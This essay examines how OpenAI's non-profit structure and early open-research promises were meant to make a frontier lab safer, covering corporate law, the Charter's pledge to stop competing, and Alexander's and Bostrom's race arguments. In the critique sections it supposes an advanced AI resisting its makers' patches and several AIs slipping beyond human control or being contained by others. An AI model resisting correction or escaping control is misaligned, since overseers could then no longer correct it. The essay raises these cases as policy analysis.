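# Non-profit governance and open research as ways to make a frontier AI lab safer

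## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and what the terms mean

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It is now a frontier lab, meaning an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its founders thought that a lab that published its research and had no shareholders would serve humanity better than a secretive lab that had to earn a profit. Critics replied that published research also reaches careless and hostile developers, and that a charity can be as reckless as a company.

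Two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, introduced the organisation in a short post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They argued that nobody could predict when AI would match human ability, and that when it did, there should be a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest. As a non-profit, OpenAI would aim to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts and code, and any patents would be "shared with the world". Donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

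The wording on openness was loose. "Strongly encouraged" left researchers and their managers free to hold a paper back, and the promise to share patents, "if any," did not require anyone to file one. The founders set no deadline for publication and named no one to check that it happened. The lab was unusual for its funding, since publishing was already common in AI research. Fortune (2015), covering the launch the same day, contrasted the new lab with AI research that was often published but guided by commercial interests.

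Two versions of the post also differ in wording. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted it on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own site ends with "as possible". Only the reprinted wording makes safety a limit on how widely AI should be distributed.

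OpenAI's legal papers set strict rules about money but make only vague commitments to openness. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015. Under that certificate, OpenAI has no stock, no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person, and any assets left if it closes must go to another charity or to a government. On openness, the certificate commits OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the board decides when that is. In the 2017 form, OpenAI added that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", which covers more than papers and code but is not a commitment.

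OpenAI made its firmest commitments to the Internal Revenue Service. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the agency in 2016 that it would regularly release its results, would share its software under open-source licences and had no plans to help develop commercial products. It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property, which would let it stop sharing its work if its policy changed. Even these commitments only described plans, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, told the reporters that an organisation may change course if it reports the change in its annual tax returns, as OpenAI had done.

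### What a non-profit is

A US non-profit corporation has no owners. It issues no stock, pays no dividends and may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) calls this rule the "nondistribution constraint". A non-profit may still earn a lot of money, as long as the money goes to its purpose. It may also pay its staff and directors reasonable salaries, though Carlson and Calder acknowledge that the law draws no clear line between a generous salary and a disguised distribution of surplus.

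Directors of a non-profit owe it three duties. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own. The duty of obedience requires them to follow the law, the mission and the governing documents, which would stop a board from quietly replacing a charitable purpose with a commercial one. Directors can meet these duties and still be wrong, provided they act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe that they are serving the organisation. With a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, one board could reasonably believe that it must delay a powerful model, and another that it must release the model quickly.

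Since no shareholder can sue, enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states. They can investigate, go to court to remove directors, and ask a judge to dissolve the corporation, but they do not run a charity's daily affairs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Rules on Who Can Sue Are Constantly Evolving* mentions others who can sometimes sue, including dissenting directors and private parties with a "special interest" in the charity. The relevant attorneys general for OpenAI are those of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it works.

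No one outside the board chose OpenAI's directors. Non-profits can have members who vote, much as shareholders do. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors were the members, so a majority of the board elected new directors and could remove existing ones, with or without cause. The board could have one to seven directors. Such a board doesn't answer to investors, or to anyone else unless an attorney general takes an interest.

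### Ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large US companies have their legal home, directors must work for the long-term value of their own company, for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders. Laster (2024) confirmed this in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a ruling of the state's specialist business court. Laster quoted a 1919 judgment against the Ford Motor Company, under which directors can choose how to pursue the stockholders' profit but cannot replace it with another end, so the common claim that directors must always maximise profit is about half true. Judges seldom second-guess how directors pursue profit when the directors are informed and have no personal stake. An ordinary company can therefore spend a year testing a product for safety, provided its board can honestly regard the testing as good for the business in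 the long run.

In a 2014 case about the craft-store chain Hobby Lobby, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the US Supreme Court that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else" (quoted by the Aspen Institute). Johnson and Millon agree in *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*, arguing that state law allows people to form a company for any lawful purpose. This conflicts with Delaware's rule less than it seems to, because the rule is a default. Laster pointed out that a company's founders can write different duties into its charter. Alito was also deciding a question of religious freedom, not what Delaware directors owe to stockholders who never agreed to a purpose other than profit.

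The default has a gap that bears directly on AI safety. The plaintiff in *McRitchie*, a stockholder in Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Meta's directors should weigh the harm its business does to the wider economy, because most stockholders own shares in many companies. Laster accepted that such harm is a real problem but rejected the argument as a statement of the law. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The standard example is a factory that saves money by polluting, whose owners keep the whole saving but bear only a small part of the damage. A lab whose mistakes would mostly harm strangers is in the same position, unless regulation or lawsuits make it pay for the damage.

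A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its charter. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013. A practice note by the law firm Morris Nichols (2020) states that directors do not have to give the named benefit priority over the other interests.

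How much this binds a board became clearer only recently. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026), decided on 29 July 2026, was the first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The company in the case, MPower, lends to international students. It was short of cash in early 2025 and accepted $20 million from two of its lenders, on terms that would raise their share of the stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote but never got one. Some of them sued the three directors who had approved the deal.

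In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors do not have that single aim, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' interests with others'. He then dismissed the case under the statute's safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To fail the last test, a company would practically have to get nothing in return. The plaintiffs had complained only about the search for a better deal and had offered no facts suggesting that the directors had neglected students or anyone else.

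A PBC board therefore has a strong legal basis for holding back a profitable model for safety reasons, and a nearly as strong one for releasing it after weighing the same risks. The PBC form permits caution more clearly than an ordinary company's does, but does little to require it.

OpenAI has used several of these forms. It was solely a non-profit from 2015 until 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, a structure known as capped profit. On 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a PBC without the cap, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and replace the PBC's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's board must consider only the mission when deciding questions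 of safety and security, instead of doing the usual balancing.

### What a lab can be open about

Openness means making research available to outsiders, and a lab can be open about one thing and closed about another.

| Kind of openness | What the lab releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Written accounts of methods and results | Learn an idea and try to rebuild it |
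| Code | The programs that train or run a model | Repeat the work, if they have the data and computing power |
| Weights | The parameters of a trained model | Run and modify the model without paying to train it |
| Data | The text, images or other material used in training | Train a similar model, or look for errors and private material |
| Safety methods | Ways of testing, monitoring and correcting models | Apply them to their own models |
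| Capabilities | What its models can do, including unreleased ones | Prepare for them, or judge how far ahead the lab is |
| Plans | Goals, timetables and rules for release | Hold the lab to them, or time a rival project |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, mainly distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because hard-to-tune settings and differences between computers often prevent readers of a paper from reproducing the system. She also noted that a lab could split a program, publishing the part that defines an advanced system's goal so that the public can judge it, and withholding the part that makes the system good at achieving that goal.

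Krakovna did not list model weights separately, and they fit her scheme badly. Someone who downloads the weights has nothing to reconstruct, because the expensive training is already done. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders mentioned papers, blog posts, code and patents, but not weights, data or safety methods.

OpenAI's promise to share its patents meant giving up the right to stop others from using the inventions. It was not a promise to reveal anything, since a patent is already a public document. The inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and in return can stop others from using it, usually until twenty years after filing. Laster gives the economic reason for this right. New knowledge benefits many people who never pay the inventor, and patents encourage invention by letting inventors capture more of that benefit. Elektor's *OpenAI*,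 a magazine report on the launch, also took the promise to mean that others could use the patents for free.

A trade secret, by contrast, protects valuable information for as long as it stays hidden, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to hide it. Rivals may use the same idea if they discover it themselves. Much of what goes into training a large model, such as the mixture of data or the order of the training steps, suits this protection because customers who use the finished model cannot see it. A lab could file no patents, keep every important method secret, and still comply with OpenAI's patent promise. Only the softer promise to encourage publishing conflicted with such secrecy.

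### Races, and two separate questions

Much of the dispute about openness involves the idea of a race, which is competition where being first matters so much that developers cut safety work to gain time. Not all competition is like this, since firms can also compete on reliability. Suppose two labs each need six more months to test a model properly. Both can wait if the second to release will still find plenty of customers. But if the first to release gains a lead that nobody can close, a lab that takes the six months could fall behind for good, so if it expects its rival to skip the tests, it has a reason to skip them too.

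The two promises of 2015 affect different parts of this situation. The promise about shareholders concerns the lab's legal form, which may change what the people in charge want or what they are able to do. A non-profit has no investors pressing for a return, which might make six months of testing easier to accept. It also has no shares to sell, which limits how much computing power it can buy.

The promise of open research concerns people outside the lab, because openness may change how fast rivals move, what malicious users can attempt, and how well outsiders can check a lab's work. Krakovna reports an early argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that openness about plans is probably helpful, while openness about technical work helps at first but can intensify a race later.

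Non-profit governance and open research are separate choices, since a charity can keep its research secret and a company with shareholders can give its models away. They may also have opposite effects on safety. Non-profit control might make a lab more careful, while the papers it publishes help a less careful competitor catch up.

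## The case for a lab that has no shareholders and shares its research

OpenAI's founders argued for their plan in private emails before they announced it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. A federal jury rejected the suit on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

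The emails, together with what the founders said in public, support an argument with four premises.

1. A lab that owes nobody a return can delay or cancel a product without costing any owner money.
2. If everyone will share in the results, losing the race matters less, so a lab has less reason to cut corners.
3. If many people hold powerful AI, no single company or person can use it to dominate the rest.
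4. If a lab works in the open, outsiders can find mistakes that it has missed or hidden.

Premises 1 and 2 are about motives, while premises 3 and 4 are about what rivals, users and critics can do once the lab has shared its work. Either pair can fail without the other. For example, if OpenAI's directors became as eager for revenue as any company's, widely shared models could still prevent a monopoly. A lab without shareholders might also be more patient than one with them, even if sharing its work turned out to help people who would misuse it.

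### No owners to pay, and a prize for everyone

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes Altman as saying in a 2017 interview that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Suppose that testing a new model properly would delay its release by six months and lose the lab $500 million in earnings. In an ordinary company, shareholders would lose that money, and they could complain, sell their shares or vote out the board. A charity would have spent the money on its mission, so its directors only have to ask whether the money or the tests would do more for the mission.

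OpenAI used similar reasoning for its 2019 capped-profit structure. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it had limited returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". An investor whose return is capped at 100 times the stake gains nothing extra if a gamble brings in 10,000 times.

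Researchers can also have a financial stake in what a lab builds, and OpenAI's founders knew this. In June 2015 Altman suggested paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk objected that the stock "muddies the alignment of incentives" and thought an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone there large counteroffers. He proposed raising all salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the next day each member of the founding team got $100,000 more. A lab without shareholders still has to compete for staff with labs that have them, and if it needs revenue to do so, delaying a product still costs it money.

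The second premise is that sharing the prize would ease the pressure to race. If the winner shares what it has built, the loser still gets much of the benefit, so a lab gives up little by spending six months on tests. In November 2015 Greg Brockman hoped to turn the field's attention to "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In race models, the same idea appears as enmity, a measure of how bad a developer thinks a rival's success would be.

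However, OpenAI's promise to share mostly affects the motives of other labs. It gives Google less to fear if OpenAI wins, but OpenAI still has reason to fear a Google victory because Google made no such promise. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. He told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people, and he wanted the lab to have a "high sense of urgency". Sharing can calm a race only if the labs trust one another to share, and the founders had started OpenAI largely because they did not trust Google.

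### Spreading power and letting outsiders check

The argument about power mattered most to Musk. In an 8 December 2015 draft of the launch announcement, he wrote that the lab's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", so that AI would extend the will of every individual and its power would not be "overly concentrated". Brockman explained how this was supposed to work in answers he prepared for Wired in March 2016. If there were many agents "with about the same capabilities", he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check."

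That is a balance-of-power argument, and it works only if capabilities stay roughly equal and defence is about as easy as attack. Keeping capabilities equal takes computing power as well as published ideas. Defence matters because a thousand well-meaning people with the same tool as one attacker are safer only if the tool helps them stop the attack. Brockman added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers, and that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Ilya Sutskever had gone further in an email that January, writing that he expected the lab to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

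The founders' plans gave a few people considerable control. Altman's proposal of June 2015 had a foundation owning the technology and using it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear, and he suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. In November he planned bylaws requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. The founders' case is therefore strongest as an argument for sharing research by default, with a small board that has no financial stake and can block a release.

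Altman (2026) still defends the premise about power, writing in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI wants the second. But in 2016 Brockman talked about giving away research, whereas Altman now writes about building products and putting easy-to-use systems in everyone's hands. Someone who downloads a model can keep it, but a ChatGPT customer depends on OpenAI, which can change the model or close the account. Wide access to such products may stop one user from dominating another, but it does much less to limit OpenAI's own power.

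In their early emails, the founders wrote little about outside checks and treated openness mainly as a way to spread power and, in Sutskever's case, to recruit. Outside checks are still a strong argument for openness. A lab that has spent a year on a model has a strong motive to believe its own favourable test results. If it releases the model and the tests, a university group with no stake in the outcome can rerun them. In 2018 Altman applied the same thinking to promises, when he said OpenAI had published its principles "so the public would hold us accountable". Outside checking also supports the legal case for a charity, because an attorney general can hardly enforce a charitable purpose without knowing what the charity is doing.

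### The pledge to stop competing

Altman meant the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which the company published in April 2018. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so safely. It worries that the last stage of development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. It therefore commits to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project.

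This promise, the most demanding in the Charter, fills part of the gap in the argument about sharing the prize because it gives OpenAI a reason to accept losing, at least to a rival it trusts. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives a typical trigger as what might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

To act on the pledge, OpenAI would have to find out how much progress a rival had made, which rivals try to keep secret. It would also have to decide that the rival was careful and had good values, when its own staff had the most to lose from that conclusion. Then it would have to estimate that the rival had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years, a forecast on which experts could easily disagree. The words "typical" and "might" in the Charter leave OpenAI free to act earlier or to decide that the time has not come.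 The Charter also doesn't say who would make the decision.

To stop competing, OpenAI would presumably have to end the training of models meant to beat the rival's and give up much of its expected revenue. The 2025 open letter suggests that OpenAI could assist by offering computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American lab or to the US government. The other lab would have to want the help, and both would need legal advice, because competition authorities tend to be suspicious when one large company agrees to stop competing with another.

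Investors were another obstacle. When OpenAI took outside capital in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial interests. Dario Amodei, who now heads the rival lab Anthropic, was then a leading safety researcher at OpenAI. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he put preserving the Charter's pledge to assist another project at the top of a ranked list of safety demands for that year's Microsoft deal, and Altman agreed. But as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. OpenAI could still halt its own work or lend out its researchers, but Microsoft could veto the fullest form of assistance, which is joining the other project.

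The pledge has become more pressing. In early 2025, Altman predicted that someone would probably develop AGI before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. If he is right, the successful project will be no more than two years from AGI by January 2027.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the pledge, but had largely stopped repeating it by 2026. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026. The agreements that allowed the 2025 restructuring also require the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a follow-up to the open letter. Yet Altman's principles of April 2026 do not include stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). In them, he expects only periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as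 guided by those new principles. In September, the campaigners were still asking the company to confirm the pledge and explain how it would carry it out.

Altman has moved towards a different idea, in which the leading labs all accept limits together. In September 2026 he told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same post praises commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Such a pact could slow all the leading labs, which the 2018 pledge could not do, but it needs rivals to agree and does not require OpenAI to let another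 lab win.

### The legal version of the case

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The non-profit would hold shares in the corporation but lose control of it, and would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

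The letter restates the founders' hopes about motives as a legal argument. Under OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one way to do so. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and no power to take actions that clearly threaten it. The signatories argued that giving up control of the lab was such a threat. They said no price could make up for it, because money could not buy the same influence over how AGI develops. They compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

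OpenAI replied that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. The letter's strongest argument is its answer that a competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins than when another lab does. According to the letter, the main reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the restructuring would remove.

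The signatories listed six safeguards that they believed the old structure provided. In October 2025, the attorneys general allowed a different restructuring, and some of the safeguards have survived better than others.

| Safeguard in the 2025 letter | How it was supposed to help | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | The board can give up revenue for the sake of safety | Survives for safety and security decisions |
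| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Someone without a financial stake can take the lab to court | The non-profit still owes this duty; the company's directors balance interests outside safety and security |
| A cap on investors' profits | Reckless gambles pay less, and the excess goes to the non-profit | Gone; the non-profit has a large shareholding instead |
| A board with an independent majority | Most directors do not profit from their own decisions | Required, but the company's board judges who is independent |
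| AGI belongs to the non-profit | Investors do not own the most powerful systems | Weaker; a clause ending Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI appears to have gone |
| The pledge to stop and assist | The lab can leave a race | The company must adopt the Charter, but has not explained how it would act on the pledge |

The entry on Microsoft comes from Willison (2026), who traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements from 2019 to April 2026, when the clause appeared to end.

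In May 2025, a few weeks after the letter, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan and said that the non-profit's board would keep control of the new company. According to Fortune (2025), Altman acknowledged that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company" but said OpenAI did not want to be one. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity was the most effective way to pursue its mission.

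A little evidence suggests that a body with a duty only to the mission will use its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaigners found this encouraging, though OpenAI had not disclosed the reasons for the delays. The testimony offers only limited support for the founders' first premise, because OpenAI had investors by then. It suggests that a committee can slow down a lab with shareholders, provided the committee does not answer to them.

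In the letter, the signatories also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date and of breaking a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. They wanted to show that OpenAI could not simply assume its own victory would be good for humanity. The examples are awkward for their case because all of this happened under the structure they wanted to keep. They admitted in a footnote that a reader might conclude the structure did not work, and replied that the right response to a breached duty is to enforce it. That is fair as a matter of law, but it makes the safeguards depend on how much the attorneys general know and how willing they are to act on it.

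Open research has almost disappeared from this version of the case. None of the letter's six demands about safeguards concerns publishing papers, code or models. The signatories rely instead on who controls the lab and who can sue. The 2026 follow-up includes requests for more openness about oversight. These are for OpenAI to disclose when the Safety and Security Committee has delayed a model, how many staff support the committee, and what the company told the committee before a serious security incident that summer.

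## The case that open research makes advanced AI more dangerous

Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the idea that spreading AI widely makes it safe. In *Should AI Be Open?*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, he accepted that sharing research would make AI harder to monopolise, but objected that it would also give the most powerful designs to the least careful people.

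Alexander imagined idealists in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They pay physicists to invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car engine. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, it explodes on the workbench and destroys half the world. The idealists send instructions to every household, and within a week both halves of the world have been destroyed. The comparison holds for advanced AI only if an honest mistake is likely and would harm everyone, which is true of few technologies.

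He then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test a system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the system that Dr. Good is still testing.

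Sam Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this assumed that the hard problem was already solved, since a bad actor can only use a superintelligent AI if someone has worked out how to control it. If Google Maps tells people to drive off a cliff, Google can patch it. But an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and tests on an early, weak version might not reveal how a much stronger one would behave.

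The essay relied heavily on the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly animal-level to far beyond human intelligence within weeks. Alexander pointed out that evolution took millions of years to produce apes with spears, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. If AI improves slowly, he wrote, many developers will have similar systems that they can adjust as they go, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. So far AI has improved over years, through a long series of models. This is closer to his slow case and weakens the version of the objection that depends on a hard takeoff. But even if progress takes years, a careless developer can still run a design before a careful one has finished testing it.

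### What OpenAI's founders conceded

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the thread from the documents in Musk's lawsuit. Hassabis was hardly neutral, since the founders had set up OpenAI to compete with his lab and shared research would erode his lead, but that doesn't affect whether Alexander's argument is sound.

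Musk passed the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever replied within an hour. He agreed that in a hard takeoff, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware to build a dangerous one. As the lab got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

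Sutskever conceded less than Alexander wanted, because he did not say that a hard takeoff was likely. But he supported sharing in the meantime because it helped with recruitment, which has nothing to do with safety. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told the public something different in the interview with Levy, promising that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

In its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) cited the email as proof that he understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) added that in June 2015 Musk had agreed to an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. The emails do support this narrow reading of OpenAI's old promises, though a company defending a lawsuit has every reason to adopt it. By January 2016 the founders and their critics agreed that a lab should stop sharing its research at some point,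 but disagreed about when.

### How shared research narrows a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander had drawn on, made a more careful version of the case that does not depend on a hard takeoff. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he separated two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness could help with the political problem while making the control problem harder.

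He argues that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers then stay close to the leader, and a lab with a small lead loses two options it may need.

A lab can use its lead to pause for safety work. Bostrom supposes that part of the method for controlling an AI can only be built after the rest of the system works, and that designing, installing and testing it takes six months. A lab with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish six months ahead of its rivals. If openness has cut its lead to two months, the same lab finishes four months behind a rival that skips the work. The lab could still choose to do the work, but the careless rival would then have the first powerful system, and the careful lab might lose any influence over what happens next.

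The number of rivals also matters, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each lab near the front has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 14% with three labs and about 64% with twenty. An agreement to wait would solve this, but Bostrom notes that agreement also gets harder as the number of labs grows.

The other lost option is using a safety method that makes the system worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader far enough ahead in technology or computing power could use the slower system for a while, until researchers found a safety method that slowed it less or governments agreed to ban the unsafe version. In a close race this wouldn't be possible, because customers and rivals would move to the faster system.

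Openness may also speed up AI development as a whole, but Bostrom expects this effect to be modest and gives it less weight. It could still hurt safety a little, because safety researchers already share most of their work and so gain less from extra openness than everyone else.

A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, used the same reasoning to criticize the founding of OpenAI. The essay argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been before, by competing closely with it. OpenAI was also making further competitors possible by sharing its results, the essay argued, and some of them might care less about safety than either lab.

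The first step in this argument is the weakest, because shared algorithms create many close rivals only if many organisations can afford to use them. OpenAI stated in its counterclaims that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018, and that progress towards AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. On those figures, Dr. Amoral could not build an advanced AI just by downloading the plans. The expense rules out most amateurs, but not rich companies and governments, and Sutskever's email was about a developer of that kind. A race among five well-funded labs can still be too close for any of them to pause.

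The strength of Bostrom's case against technical openness also depends on values. It is much stronger for someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today. That person would wait for superintelligent AI, because future generations would lose everything in a disaster and very little from a delay of a few years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and who expects superintelligent AI to extend their lives, could accept some extra risk to get it sooner, since Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the human population dies each year.

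### Whether many AIs would hold each other in check

Altman and Greg Brockman replied to such worries by saying that many AIs of similar ability would hold each other in check. Bostrom considers this possible solution to the control problem and finds it "quite problematic".

He first questions whether the other AIs would be on humanity's side. Competition among humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. A balance of power among AIs might leave people as bystanders, and one technical breakthrough could end that balance.

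His second doubt is about openness in particular. Labs that can freely use the same code have less reason to write their own, so their AIs may share a flaw. Suppose five AIs have independent designs, each with a 10% chance of a flaw that puts the AI beyond human control. The chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If all five are copies of one public design, that chance rises to 10%, and if they did fail, no sound AI would be left to contain them.

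On the same numbers, copying also has an advantage, because the chance that at least one AI fails is 10% with five copies and about 41% with five independent designs. So variety is safer if four working AIs can contain one that has failed, but copying is safer if a single failure is enough for a disaster. The many-AIs reply depends on containment working, and openness pushes labs towards copies, which would make containment impossible.

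Bostrom calls the net effect of openness on diversity ambiguous, because a single secretive developer might also build several AIs with the same flaw. He also describes conditions in which the reply would succeed. AIs with different goals could compete to serve people, much as companies compete for customers, even if they all had the same design. For that to last, he thinks a state would probably have to be strong enough to enforce the law against the AIs. Without such a state, people might live like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

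Containment is also harder where attack is easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a destructive microbe that is cheap to engineer but very expensive to protect against. If many groups can make it, someone will probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose.

### A policy that can change and releases that cannot

Openness might still reduce the pressure to race. Bostrom argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even when they lose. But that depends on whether the winner shares at the end, when it has the most to give up.

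His argument about pausing supports the opposite conclusion, because a lab most needs its lead at the end. Early openness is much less risky, since if dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a lab publishes now would have spread by then anyway. So the safest plan seems to be starting open and closing later, as Sutskever proposed. But Bostrom argues that a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the results. Someone at DeepMind who read Sutskever's email in 2016 would have learned that OpenAI would share its papers for now. They would have had no reason to slow down, because they still couldn't have reliably known who would benefit from the final system.

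The founders also promised to share the benefits of AI even if they kept some of the science secret. In his March 2016 answers for Wired, which are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". A lab could in principle keep that promise while withholding research, but rivals can't verify it the way they can check whether a paper is online, because it depends on what a future board does with the profits. Bostrom suggests firmer ways to align rivals' interests, such as owning shares in one another or setting up joint research ventures. A lab that owns part of its competitor benefits when the competitor succeeds, even if no one publishes anything.

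Closing later also requires someone to notice when to do it. Sutskever's trigger for closing was getting "closer to building AI", but he was responding to the scenario of a hard takeoff, in which there would be little or no warning. The lab might also find it hard to close because it would have recruited researchers by letting them publish, and some could leave if it stopped. Bostrom adds that if closing is harder than opening up, a lab that starts open gives up a valuable option.

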